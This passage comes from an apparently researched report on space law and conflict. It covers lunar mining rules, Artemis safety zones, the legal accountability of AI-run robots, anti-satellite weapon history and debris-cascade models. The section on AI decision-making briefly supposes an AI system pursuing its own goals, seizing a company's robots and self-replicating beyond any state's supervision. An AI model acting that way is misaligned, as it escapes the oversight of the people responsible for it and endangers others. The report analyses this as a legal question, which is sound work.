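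The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to prevent this. It treats the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind and requires its parties to set up an international regime that shares the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries. But it had only 18 parties in March 2023, and Saudi Arabia had already given notice that it was leaving. According to Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy, none of the parties was a spacefaring nation. China, Russia and the United States all stayed out (Exovera, 2025). As Canada told the subcommittee, the idea of common heritage therefore doesn't apply to most states.

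Di Mei, a legal scholar at Shenzhen University, proposes a compromise in which private companies may extract resources as long as their use is not exclusive. This would work well for plentiful resources like lunar soil, but would be harder to apply to a small patch of ice, where almost any serious mine would leave too little for a second.

### Are safety zones a form of possession?

NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) set out principles for civil exploration of the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids. Eight countries signed in October 2020, and 70 had signed by July 2026, according to The Space Review's *Two futures on the Moon*. The Accords are a political commitment, not a treaty. Signatories affirm that extracting resources does not "inherently" constitute national appropriation, which is the core of the American view.

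The Accords also provide for safety zones, which are areas where an operation, or an accident during it, could reasonably cause harmful interference. The practical reason for them is that a rocket landing on the Moon blasts dust and gravel sideways at high speed and could wreck equipment nearby. The operator's government announces the zone to the other signatories and the UN, and explains its size if another signatory asks. Other signatories agree to give notice and coordinate before they work inside it. The zone should shrink or grow with the operation, and end when the operation does.

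Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy object that only vague terms such as "reasonable" limit the size and duration of safety zones under the Artemis Accords. At sea, a coastal state may set a safety zone of up to 500 metres around an offshore platform, but the Accords set no maximum. A mine that ran for fifty years could keep its "temporary" zone the whole time, and if everyone else stayed out, the operator would have most of the benefits of ownership.

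The wording of the Accords doesn't support this outcome, because signatories also promise to respect free access to all areas, and their duty to coordinate doesn't require them to stay away. But the operator's own government decides how large the zone is, and no outside body reviews its decision. The objection is therefore a good reason to worry about how states might use the zones, but not a good reason to reject the idea of having them.

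The Accords might also give first movers a subtler advantage. When lawyers interpret an unclear treaty, they look at how its parties have applied it, and countries that reach the Moon early will create most of that practice. The Space Review article, an opinion piece, argues that the United States should use this approach to settle unclear points through its own laws and the Accords, because rivals would never agree to a better treaty. But practice counts for much less when other parties object to it, and Russia objects regularly.

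### China, Russia and the UN talks

China and Russia have not signed the Accords, and Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy point out that American law would prevent China from joining. The two countries plan their own base, the International Lunar Research Station. TASS reported that they signed a memorandum in May 2025 on building a power station for it.

Of the two, Russia is more hostile to the American approach. It told the subcommittee it was particularly concerned about attempts to legalize ownership of extracted minerals through national laws, and about "security zones" on celestial bodies. It fears that unilateral interpretations will make a common rule impossible later. A Russian paper published by UNOOSA, the UN's space office, suggests monitoring, control over licensing, and possibly a special international body.

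China's position leaves it more freedom. In an early 2024 submission, China's delegation wrote that non-appropriation applies to the exploitation of space resources, and that the UN should work out what this means in practice. It did not say whether a miner may own extracted ice. It also asked for rules against using up deposits and for closer state supervision of companies. Yet the same submission describes plans to look for ice at the Moon's south pole and test the use of local resources at the station. China has endorsed a statement by developing countries that expresses concern about national mining laws, but it clearly doesn't want a ban on mining.

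A UN working group is trying to write principles that all these countries can accept. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, July 2025) separates wording that has general support, including free access and non-appropriation, from wording that doesn't. The wording without general support includes the clause that extraction is not inherently appropriation, the right to set up temporary safety zones, and a duty to avoid depleting a site. There was still no common understanding on the extraction clause that October, according to *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (Space Renaissance International, 2025).

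According to a United Nations transcript, the group planned in April 2026 to circulate a consolidated draft by early September, meet again on 24 September and reach consensus by 2027. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space at about that time. But these principles won't be binding. Britain wants them to use "should" instead of "shall", and the United States told the subcommittee that space needs no further binding agreements on fundamental issues. A separate UN team is studying a possible international mechanism for consulting about lunar activities, according to the transcript of the session's opening.

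### Robots around an ice deposit

Suppose a company from country A finds an ice deposit 2 km across. It places six robots evenly around the edge and asks everyone to stay 500 metres away from each of them. The six circular zones just touch, so a rover from country B could not drive to the ice without entering one. Country A has signed the Accords and country B has not.

No court has ruled on a case like this, so the table gives the most natural reading of the Outer Space Treaty.

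| What the company does | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lands with A's authorization and surveys the ice | Lawful | Articles I and VI |
| Leaves its robots around the edge | Lawful | Free use under Article I, and it still owns them under Article VIII |
| Asks others to give notice before coming close | Lawful | It is only a request, and Article IX encourages consultation |
| Digs up some ice and sells the water | Disputed | "Use" in Article I against "any other means" in Article II |
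| Digs up all the ice | Disputed, with a weaker case for the company | Nothing useful is left for others |
| Blocks B's rover, which has given notice and poses no danger | Barred | Free access under Article I |
| Declares the deposit its property, with A's support | Barred | Article II |
| Guards the ring with armed robots | Barred | Peaceful purposes under Article IV |

Only Country A has direct legal power over the company. It can withdraw the licence, impose fines or seize assets on Earth, and Article VI obliges it to make sure the company complies with the treaty. But A may be happy with the ring, particularly if it buys the water.

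Country B has fewer options. It can ask for consultations, in which A has to talk but doesn't have to give way. The International Court of Justice can hear the case only if both countries have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council could act, but country A is likely to be the United States, China or Russia, each of which has a veto. B could also impose sanctions or refuse to trade with the company.

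B's best remedy may be to announce a route and drive the rover through the ring. The request to keep away doesn't bind B, and if one of A's robots rammed the rover, A might have to pay for the damage. B would owe compensation if it carelessly drove its rover into a robot. Only countries that can put a rover on the Moon have this remedy, so the right of free access is least useful to the countries furthest behind.

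### When an AI system makes the decisions

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for all their "national activities" in space, including those of private companies. The appropriate state has to authorize what a company does and supervise it continuously. The treaty has no exception for decisions that software makes. Its drafters were not thinking about AI, though, so applying it to AI is an inference from the text.

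The easiest case is a company that uses AI to run its robots. Its government is responsible for what the AI does, just as it would be for a human manager's choices. If the AI blocked a rover, the government could not excuse this by pointing out that no person had ordered it. Supervision plausibly means that the state sets limits, checks that the system stays within them and is able to stop it. It cannot mean approving every decision, since regulators already accept that Starlink's software makes hundreds of manoeuvres a day that nobody approves. Such supervision is fairly simple in Earth orbit, but on Mars a regulator might learn of a problem 22 minutes late, and the order to stop would take another 22 minutes to arrive.

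The treaty also doesn't define the "appropriate" state. A company could register in one country, launch from a second and run its control centre in a third, then favour whichever had the weakest rules, as shipowners do with flags of convenience. Article VII limits this because a country that launches an object, pays for its launch or provides the launch site is liable for damage the object causes to others, and so has a reason to check what is being launched.

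Supervision fails in a different way if a small group controls both the AI and the government. Article VI relies on a state that is willing to refuse its own companies permission, and here the same people would run the company and supervise it. Other countries could still hold the state responsible if they had any means of putting pressure on it.

An AI system acting on its own goals might have no state supervising it, but it still wouldn't be an independent party under the Outer Space Treaty. It couldn't request consultations under Article IX, for example, because only states can. If it had taken over an American company's robots, the United States would still have jurisdiction over them and might be liable for the damage they did, despite having lost control of them. The United States might also have breached Article VI by failing to supervise them.

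This chain of responsibility might not extend to machines built by other machines. Liability and registration both depend on someone having launched an object from Earth, and a robot made on the Moon from lunar metal was never launched. Article VIII lists objects "constructed on a celestial body" as examples of launched objects, so it may cover only those assembled from parts that came from Earth. If 100 launched robots doubled their number ten times, fewer than one in a thousand of the resulting 102,400 would have come from Earth. Freeland and Ahmed list the registration of objects built from space resources as a possible topic for future rules.

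If a state or company directed the newer robots, Article VI would still apply, because it covers activities as well as launched objects. Otherwise, the robots might have no launching state, registry or legal owner. States might then treat them like ships without nationality, which warships may board under the law of the sea because no country protects them. If the same reasoning applied in space, states could seize or disable the robots without violating anyone's rights. They would probably have to use force, since an AI system of this kind has no licence they could revoke and may have no bank account they could freeze.

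### Could someone lawfully take over the Sun's energy?

One view is that existing law already permits a peaceful takeover of solar energy. Sunlight is not territory, and nearly all of it now goes unused. Article I allows any state to collect it, and Article VIII protects the collectors. Most of the rules that restrain a lunar base, including the right of others to visit and the ban on military installations, don't apply to machines in open space. The Accords don't cover orbits around the Sun. The UN draft's definition of space resources would exclude solar energy under bracketed wording that states haven't agreed on. China has said that other frameworks can deal with solar energy.

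The opposite view is that non-appropriation forbids a takeover. Article II covers all of outer space and rules out appropriation by use as well as by formal claim. Russia explicitly counts energy and orbits as space resources. A swarm of collectors that took nearly all the sunlight, or filled the best orbits so densely that others could not use them, would leave other countries with a legal freedom of use that they could not exercise. Shading a rival's collectors would also cause the kind of harmful interference that Article IX is meant to prevent.

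Both views go too far. A collector that leaves plenty of light and room for others is lawful, or else every satellite with a solar panel would be illegal. A swarm that excluded everyone else would be very hard to reconcile with Articles I and II, even if its owner never claimed sovereignty or used force. The treaty sets no threshold between these cases. A swarm that caught a millionth of the Sun's output would have to double about 19 times to catch half of it, and each doubling would look much like the one before. A rival that objected after the tenth doubling, when the swarm caught about a thousandth of the Sun's output, would have to explain what had changed since the ninth.

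## What has the record of anti-satellite weapons shown?

A rival that cannot stop an early actor through the law might attack its satellites instead. An anti-satellite weapon, or ASAT, is any means of destroying or disabling a satellite. Direct-ascent weapons are missiles that fly from the Earth to the target without entering orbit, while co-orbital weapons enter orbit first and then approach it. The United States, the Soviet Union, Russia, China and India have all destroyed satellites in tests, but only their own. No state has used a direct-ascent weapon against another state's satellite, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*.

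### From nuclear warheads to direct hits

The first anti-satellite missiles were not accurate enough to hit a satellite. In October 1959, an American missile called Bold Orion passed 6.4 km from the satellite Explorer VI. Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) lists the test as a success. A nuclear warhead could disable a satellite at that distance.

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 km above the Pacific. This test, Starfish Prime, was a study of nuclear effects and had no target in orbit, yet it disabled more satellites than any weapons test since. The damage came from radiation, because a bomb makes no blast wave in a vacuum. The explosion released electrons that the Earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt around the planet, and satellites were damaged each time they crossed it. At least six failed over the following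 months, about a third of those in low orbit, including Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite. The belt also harmed satellites launched after the explosion, such as Telstar 1, an American communications satellite that went up the next day and also failed.

The United States then deployed a weapon that worked in much the same way. Program 437, in service until the early 1970s, put 1.4-megaton warheads on missiles that could reach satellites up to 1,300 km high. The warhead would probably have destroyed anything within 8 km, and the radiation would have spread much further. The United States could have lost many of its own satellites if it had used the weapon in a war. Crews tested the missile about ten times by flying it past old rocket stages and other debris without setting off a warhead.

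The Soviet Union built a co-orbital weapon that needed no nuclear warhead. The interceptor, called Istrebitel Sputnikov or "satellite fighter", changed its orbit several times to pass close to the target, then exploded into shrapnel with an effective range of 50 metres. Tests against targets in orbit ran from 1968 to 1982. They left nearly 900 pieces of debris larger than 10 cm, according to Secure World Foundation's *Russian Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). The weapon remained unreliable to the end. Two interceptors failed against the same target in 1977, and another missed its target that December. One missed twice in 1980, and two more failed in 1981.

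In September 1985 an American F-15 fighter launched a missile that destroyed Solwind, an ageing solar observatory 555 km up, by colliding with it. The missile carried no explosive because a collision at several kilometres per second does more damage than an explosive would. Although the missile had worked, the Reagan administration cancelled the programme in 1988 because of its cost, technical problems and political opposition. The US Air Force had planned to deploy 112 of the missiles, but its contractor had made only 15 by then.

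### Four satellites since 2007

On 11 January 2007 a Chinese missile hit FengYun 1C, an old weather satellite, at an altitude of 865 km, creating the largest debris cloud in history. China has run more than a dozen tests of direct-ascent weapons since 2005, but this is the only one that left long-lived debris, according to Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). Most of the later tests seem to have used ballistic missiles as targets, which leave nothing in orbit. By 2021 American intelligence had concluded that China had anti-satellite missiles in service, so China apparently needed to hit only one real satellite before fielding them.

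The United States shot down USA 193, a failed spy satellite, in February 2008. A navy cruiser fired a missile-defence interceptor with modified software and hit the satellite about 240 km up, shortly before it would have fallen to Earth. The stated reason was safety, because the satellite carried 1,000 pounds of toxic fuel in a tank that would probably have survived re-entry. U.S. Strategic Command rejected any comparison with the Chinese test, saying the American shot was as low as was reasonable, while debris from the Chinese one would last 100 years. The difference in debris is real, but the shot also showed that the United States could turn a missile-defence interceptor into an anti-satellite weapon by changing its software. No other country can check how many interceptors have had that change.

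India tried to hit its satellite Microsat-R in February 2019, but the missile failed 30 seconds into its flight. A second attempt in March succeeded at an altitude of about 300 km. The debris took more than three years to clear, according to Secure World Foundation's *Indian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), although Indian officials had said that all of it would be gone within 45 days.

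In November 2021 Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet satellite, 470 km up. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, sheltered in their capsules. Russia's foreign ministry said the debris threatened nobody. U.S. Space Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021) gave an initial count of more than 1,500 trackable pieces and an estimate of hundreds of thousands of smaller ones. The number of catalogued pieces later passed 1,800, of which about 67 were still in orbit in February 2024, according to Secure World Foundation's *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024).

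| Test | Altitude of target | Fragments catalogued | How long they stayed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1968–1982 | 230–1,000 km | Nearly 900 | Some are still in orbit |
| United States, 1985 | 555 km | 285 | Nearly 19 years |
| China, 2007 | 865 km | About 3,530 | Most are still in orbit |
| United States, 2008 | 240 km | 174 | About 20 months |
| India, 2019 | About 300 km | 130 | More than three years |
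| Russia, 2021 | 470 km | More than 1,800 | About 4% were left after 27 months |

### Why altitude matters more than size

Trackers catalogued 20 times as many fragments from China's FengYun 1C as from USA 193, even though USA 193 weighed about 2,300 kg, more than twice as much, and so should have broken into more pieces. Microsat-R was closer to FengYun 1C in mass, at 740 kg according to the defence publisher Janes, and it too left only a small fraction of the debris that FengYun 1C did.

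The explanation is air drag, because the atmosphere has no sharp upper edge and is roughly a thousand times denser at 300 km than at 850 km. A fragment in the lower orbit keeps hitting this thin air, loses speed and falls. Many fragments from a low test fall before anyone can catalogue them, which partly explains why the counts for 2008 and 2019 are so small.

An anti-satellite test at low altitude can still throw debris high. When a collision knocks a fragment forwards, the fragment climbs on the far side of the Earth, but its orbit brings it back to about the height of the collision on every lap. Nine months after India's test, 18 of 125 well-tracked fragments were still in orbit, and one was climbing as high as 1,760 km, according to the satellite tracker Marco Langbroek, quoted in Main Engine Cut Off's *Mission Shakti, 9 Months Later* (2019). Reaching that height from 280 km takes a forward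 kick of less than 400 metres per second, about 5% of orbital speed. Debris from a test below the International Space Station could therefore threaten satellites far above it. But all 18 fragments also dipped below about 280 km on each lap, where the air slowed them and eventually brought them down.

Most of FengYun 1C's fragments never get that low. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* reported that 2,747 of the 3,532 fragments, or 78%, were still in orbit in June 2023, more than 16 years after the test. Only 9% of the fragments from Russia's test were still in orbit by then, 19 months after it. The Chinese fragments made up about 36% of all tracked objects between 840 and 860 km.

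The four countries' tests have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit, according to Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*. The figures in its 2025 report were 6,851 and 2,920, so about 200 pieces fell out of orbit between the two counts. Nearly 2,500 of the pieces still in orbit in April 2025 came from FengYun 1C. They made up almost 19% of all tracked debris, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Most of the others must be Soviet, since the American and Indian debris is no longer in orbit and few of the Russian fragments remain.

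The record therefore shows that a country trying to deny an orbit to others can create either debris that clears within a few years or debris that may outlast the conflict. In both cases, the attacker's own satellites have to fly through it. Fragments might also multiply through further collisions, but no test has ever set off such a debris cascade.

### What countries use in wartime

Destructive tests attract the most attention, but the main finding of Secure World Foundation's 2026 report is that only non-destructive methods are being used in active conflicts. The report covers 13 countries and five kinds of counterspace weapon, meaning any weapon against satellites or the systems that support them. The five are direct-ascent weapons, co-orbital weapons, electronic warfare, directed energy such as lasers, and cyberattack.

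The best-known cyberattack came on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine. Hackers broke into the network that managed KA-SAT, a satellite belonging to the American company Viasat, and sent commands that wiped the memory of customers' modems. Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe stopped working, and Viasat had to ship thousands of replacements. A German company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. The attack required no rocket and did not damage the satellite. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

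*The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) counts 161 cyber operations by both sides against the space sector in the Ukraine war between February 2022 and March 2025. Most did far less damage than the Viasat attack, and some were inept. When the Finnish company ICEYE agreed to supply Ukraine with radar images, a pro-Russian group called for an attack on the company but gave out the address of a European Space Agency website. The count is therefore better evidence of interest in attacking satellites than of success.

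Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise. Ukraine came to depend on Starlink after the invasion, and Russia soon began jamming the terminals near the front. SpaceX changed the terminals' software within days, and service improved. But in May 2024, Ukrainian soldiers reported serious interruptions as Russia opened a new offensive near Kharkiv. A jammer usually has to be near the terminal, and the effect ends when it stops transmitting. So Russia has been able to block Starlink in some places at some times, but has never come close to shutting it down.

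Spoofing, which sends false signals instead of noise, can affect a larger area. Samson and Brett report that Iran used it in January 2026 to push its population off Starlink during protests, though only briefly. They also describe Russian troops using Starlink until Ukraine and SpaceX worked out restrictions to stop them. SpaceX could cut off an army because it alone decides which terminals the network serves. That kind of control may be more useful to an early leader than any weapon.

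Lasers can dazzle a satellite's camera or permanently damage it. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* describes several Chinese ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage sensors, and says China may have lasers strong enough to damage a satellite's structure by the late 2020s. It also says Russia has given its Peresvet laser to five missile divisions to stop satellites from seeing where their missiles go. The Space Force competes with both countries and has budgets to defend, so its forecasts deserve some caution. France and Germany are also interested in lasers for non-destructive use, according to Secure World Foundation.

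### Inspectors or weapons?

Close approaches are harder to classify because a satellite that can inspect, refuel or tow another could also disable it. In January 2022 China's SJ-21 docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it into a graveyard orbit above the geostationary belt. This was useful for clearing debris, but SJ-21 could presumably also tow away a working satellite against its owner's wishes.

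Some Russian activity is more suspicious. In 2020 the satellite Cosmos 2543 came within 30 km of an American spy satellite, according to Pfrang and Walton's *History of Rendevous & Proximity Operations in Space*. That July it released an object at about 700 km per hour near another Russian satellite. An inspection satellite has no obvious reason to be released that fast, and the United States called the release a weapons test. The Space Review reported that in August 2022 Russia launched Cosmos 2558 into what appeared to be the same orbital plane as another American spy satellite.

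Clayton Swope of CSIS, a Washington think tank, thinks a satellite that matches another's orbital plane is more worrying than one that makes a single close pass. Two satellites share a plane when their orbits have the same tilt and the same orientation around the Earth, he explained in CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026). One can then reach the other with little fuel, and satellites that take pictures or provide internet service rarely need to line up this way. The U.S. Space Force reports that in May 2026 Russia spent a lot of fuel moving four military satellites close to a Western commercial radar satellite that Ukraine was using. Russia has also called commercial satellites that help Ukraine's military "legitimate targets".

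Pfrang and Walton's list shows that American satellites have also inspected others in geostationary orbit since at least the 1990s. In August 2020, the American USA 271 approached China's SJ-20, which quickly moved away. The list contains many such encounters but no confirmed attack, so for now close approaches seem to be a mixture of spying, practice and signalling. This is only limited reassurance, because an interceptor could stay near its target for months while looking exactly like an inspection satellite.

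### Russia's suspected nuclear weapon

In February 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, which officials later described as a satellite designed to carry a nuclear device. The U.S. Space Force says the weapon could threaten all satellites. Russia denies having such a project. American officials have linked the weapon to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 km up, where radiation is high and other satellites are few. Russia says Cosmos 2553 is testing electronics. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. China abstained, and the other 13 members voted for it.

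Nearly all the public evidence comes from the American government, which has not released the underlying intelligence. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), a study by the American think tank FPRI, describes serious Russian investment in making low orbit unusable in a nuclear conflict. It also refers to the testing of nuclear-armed satellites, but nothing public shows that Russia has put a warhead in orbit. Russia's veto of the resolution is suggestive, though Russia argued at the time that the resolution was too narrow because it left out other weapons.

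A nuclear anti-satellite weapon makes some military sense for Russia, which managed only 17 launches in 2025. A country that far behind cannot match a constellation of thousands of satellites or shoot them down one by one, and it would lose fewer satellites than the constellation's owner if low orbit became unusable. It would still lose some, and would wreck those of its partner China, which had about 1,500 payloads in orbit by June 2026. It is uncertain how many satellites one explosion would disable today, because that depends on the bomb, its altitude and how well each satellite tolerates radiation. Starfish Prime is the only real precedent for damaging many satellites at once, and only about two dozen were in orbit at the time.

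### Has anyone agreed to stop?

In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent weapons, and more than 30 other countries have since made similar pledges. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for an American-led resolution calling on all states to do the same. China and Russia voted against it, and India abstained. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites this way, only the United States has made the pledge.

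The resolution isn't binding, and it covers only missile tests. A state may still develop the missiles, deploy them or use them in a war, and may test co-orbital weapons. China and Russia have long wanted a different measure, a treaty against placing weapons in space. To support their case, they can cite Golden Dome, the American missile-defence plan, which includes interceptors in orbit that could probably also attack satellites.

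The Federation of American Scientists argues that states would lose little by giving up destructive tests, because the tests have low military value. The debris endangers everyone, including the testing state and its allies, so a test is a clumsy way to threaten a particular enemy. Rivals also learn little from a test, because they already know who has missile-defence interceptors and can estimate how high a missile can reach from its range. A missile with a range of 2,000 km can typically lift the same payload to about 1,000 km. States do not need to hit a satellite to check that the weapon works, because satellites follow predictable paths and release no decoys, which makes them easier targets than warheads.

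China's experience supports the last point, since it kept developing its missiles for years without hitting another satellite. The argument is weaker on politics. Secure World Foundation thinks a prime motive for India's test was to make sure a future ban would treat India as an existing power. If so, the test had a value separate from proving that a missile works. A ban would also give countries that have already tested a modest first-mover advantage, because they would keep what they learned while newcomers could not get the same proof.

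### Could these weapons defeat a large constellation?

Every satellite that a direct-ascent weapon has destroyed was on a path the attacker knew well, and none manoeuvred to avoid the weapon. Manoeuvring might not have helped much. A missile reaches low orbit in about ten minutes, and in that time the weak electric thrusters on a Starlink satellite would move it by tens of metres, which an interceptor could easily correct for.

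A large constellation is hard to destroy because it has so many satellites. The highest planned rate of attack in Secure World Foundation's account of Russian weapons was for Kontakt, a Soviet missile designed for launch from a fighter. Soviet documents set a target of at least 24 satellites in 36 hours, or 16 a day, though it's unclear whether the missile was ever tested. At that rate, destroying 11,000 Starlink satellites would take nearly two years and at least 11,000 missiles. If each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX already needs to launch about six replacements a day to maintain a fleet of that size, and continuing at that pace during the attack would extend the campaign to about three years.

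This estimate assumes that the attacker has to destroy every satellite, but destroying some of them might be enough. Losing a third of the fleet would leave gaps in coverage, and SpaceX has only a few launch sites, which are easier to hit than thousands of moving satellites. The estimate also assumes that missiles stay scarce. An actor with highly automated factories could build many more missiles, just as its rival could build many more satellites. No test so far has shown which would be cheaper to produce in bulk.

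## Could debris keep rivals from leaving Earth?

Debris that ruined satellites might still let most rockets leave Earth, because crossing a crowded orbit is easier than staying in it. The worst case is Kessler syndrome, in which collisions create fragments faster than they fall out of orbit. Space4 Center's *Why ‘Kessler Syndrome’ could turn from a hypothetical to a space disaster* (2025) describes a chain reaction that could make satellites inoperable and bring space exploration to a "grinding halt". If debris did halt exploration, an actor that had already settled beyond Earth could trap everyone else by setting off the chain reaction in low orbit.

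### How one collision leads to another

In *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (1978), NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais described how collisions between satellites could create a belt of debris around the Earth. Each collision leaves fragments, and each fragment raises the chance of another collision. Kessler and Cour-Palais predicted that under certain conditions the belt could begin to form before 2000 and become a significant problem in the 21st century. They also thought that early limits on launches and better operating practices could delay it considerably.

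The first collision between two intact satellites happened in February 2009, when Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, hit the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 about 780 km above Earth at 11.5 km per second. The crash left more than 2,000 trackable fragments but did not set off a cascade.

A satellite breakup can set off a growing chain of collisions if, on average, more than one of its fragments destroys another satellite before falling out of orbit. If the average is below one, the chain dies out. *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* (Lewis and Kessler, 2025) estimates that the breakup of a typical satellite leaves about 112 fragments heavy enough to destroy another satellite of the same mass. Extra satellites give the fragments more targets, and the thinner air at higher altitudes gives them more time to hit one.

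### A model with one equation

Fin Moorhouse models this with a single equation in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note that he calls rough and in which many of the inputs are guesses:

dN/dt = L − λN + βN²

Here N is the number of objects in low orbit, L is the number launched each year, λ is the share that leaves orbit each year, and β sets how quickly collisions add fragments. The collision term contains N² because twice as many objects make four times as many pairs that could collide.

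Debris levels off only if removals can keep up with launches and collisions together. With N objects in orbit, removals exceed the fragments added by collisions by λN − βN², which reaches its maximum of λ²/4β at N = λ/2β. If the launch rate L is above that maximum, N grows without limit from any starting point. If L is below it, N settles at a stable level, unless it starts above a second, higher level, in which case it also grows without limit. If all launches stopped, N would still grow if it were above λ/β, because collisions would add fragments faster than objects were removed.

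Moorhouse tries two values of λ, with 20,000 objects at the start, L = 3,000 and β = 10⁻⁶.

| | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time an object stays in orbit | 20 years | About 8 years |
| Most objects a year that orbit can absorb (λ²/4β) | 625 | 3,600 |
| Result of launching 3,000 a year | Runs away | Settles near 35,500 objects |
| Tipping point if launches continue | None, since it always runs away | About 84,500 objects |
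| Tipping point if launches stop (λ/β) | 50,000 objects | 120,000 objects |

With λ = 0.05, the number of objects reaches about 45,000 after ten years, 83,000 after twenty and infinity after 34. Stopping all launches would reverse the growth only if it happened within the first 12 years or so, before the number passes 50,000.

The stable case is not very secure either. Operators put more than 4,000 new payloads into orbit in 2025, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026). At that rate, the model predicts runaway growth even with λ = 0.12. But β looks too high. With 20,000 objects, it implies that collisions create 400 new fragments a year, equivalent to a crash the size of the 2009 one every six years, and only one crash that size has happened so far. Small changes in these numbers turn a stable orbit into a runaway one, so the model is better for understanding the mechanism than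 for forecasting.

The model also puts every object at the same altitude, although a fragment at 300 km falls much sooner than one at 850 km. It treats a satellite that can dodge debris the same as a spent rocket stage that can't. And it allows a finite mass of metal to turn into infinitely many fragments.

Moorhouse corrects for part of this. If every satellite breaks into 1,000 pieces, each a tenth as wide, a million times as many pairs could collide. But each piece has only a hundredth of the target area, so collisions become only 10,000 times as frequent. The collision term should then grow as N to the power 4/3 rather than N². Small pieces also carry too little energy to break up large ones. Both effects slow the runaway and eventually end it.

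### What more detailed models show

ESA simulates orbital debris over the next 200 years, using the actual altitudes, sizes and masses of objects in orbit. It runs each scenario 100 times because chance collisions make every run different. Even if nobody launched anything again, debris in low orbit would probably increase as dead objects already there continued to collide. If present trends continued, the collision rate would rise exponentially, and the overall risk would reach four times the level that ESA treats as a first target for sustainability. ESA attributes about 96% of today's risk in orbit to dead satellites and rocket stages, and 65% to rocket stages alone.

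These results support Kessler and Cour-Palais, but debris grows much more slowly over 200 years than the popular image of a cascade suggests. Lewis and Kessler found that by March 2025 there were enough satellites and rocket stages at almost every altitude between 520 and 1,000 km to reach or exceed the runaway threshold. They define "runaway" as fragments increasing without limit over unlimited time, so the first decades could look fairly uneventful. They left out avoidance manoeuvres, which they thought might help, though they were uncertain how much.

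Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, adds collision-avoidance manoeuvres to the analysis. He tests 16 existing or planned constellations, each in an otherwise empty orbit, and assumes that the manoeuvres prevent 99% of collisions and that only 1% of satellites fail. Six of the 16 might still cause runaway debris growth, including SpaceX's Starmind, as originally proposed, and China's Guowang. The risk depends on more than the number of satellites. Starlink's 15,000 planned satellites for phones pass the test, while a European constellation of only 528 exceeds a lower threshold, above which debris increases but eventually levels off.

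The need for these avoidance manoeuvres makes low orbit dependent on systems that have to keep working. In *An Orbital House of Cards*, Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) calculate how soon two objects would pass close enough to risk a collision if every satellite stopped manoeuvring, for example after a solar storm or a software failure. The expected time was 164 days at the start of 2018, 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days in May 2026. The threshold for satellites is 10 metres, so such a pass could still be a near miss. With stricter distances, the 2025 figure is 23 days.

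Thiele and colleagues emphasize that their figure is not a countdown to a cascade, which would take decades to centuries to develop. They compare a major collision to the Exxon Valdez oil spill, in that the damage would be serious but satellites would keep operating at higher risk. An actor that wanted to trap its rivals quickly could not rely on a cascade, because the rivals could keep launching for most of that time.

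### Crossing the debris

The formula for close passes between satellites also gives the expected number of fatal hits on a rocket as it climbs:

E = nσvT

Here n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the area the rocket presents to them, and v and T are again relative speed and time. If hits are random, the rocket's chance of getting through without a fatal hit is e^(−E).

Moorhouse bases his estimate of today's risk on satellites. He estimates that a satellite with an area of one square metre has between 0.0001 and 0.001 fatal collisions a year, or very roughly 10⁻¹¹ per second. A rocket with an area of 100 square metres takes about 500 seconds to climb from 250 to 1,250 km, where most of the debris is. Multiplying the collision rate by the rocket's area and climb time gives an E of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one lost rocket in two million launches. The true risk may be lower,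 because many satellites are much larger than one square metre.

ESA's debris estimates provide a check on this. In August 2024, it estimated that there were 54,000 objects larger than 10 cm in orbit, including about 9,300 working satellites, along with 1.2 million between 1 and 10 cm and 130 million between 1 mm and 1 cm. The smallest group is lethal non-trackable debris, which is too small to track but can end a mission. If all these objects were between 250 and 1,250 km and every hit destroyed the rocket, E would be about 10⁻⁴, or one lost rocket in 10,000. That is far too high, since many of the objects are elsewhere and most small hits do little harm, but it would still be small compared with the risk of ordinary engine and structural failures.

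After a severe cascade, the risk would be much higher. Moorhouse supposes that 45,000 tonnes of satellites break up, compared with about 650 tonnes of fragments today, and calculates that this would make orbit 100 to 1,000 times as dangerous. This seems to be a slip, because he assumes that the danger rises in proportion to the mass of debris, and 45,000 tonnes is only about 70 times 650. He then multiplies the danger by up to 400 in case the fragments grind each other down to the most dangerous sizes, and by 50 in case launch traffic is much heavier. With the slip corrected, the danger would be 3,500 to 1.4 million times today's, a range that still includes the 500,000 he uses.

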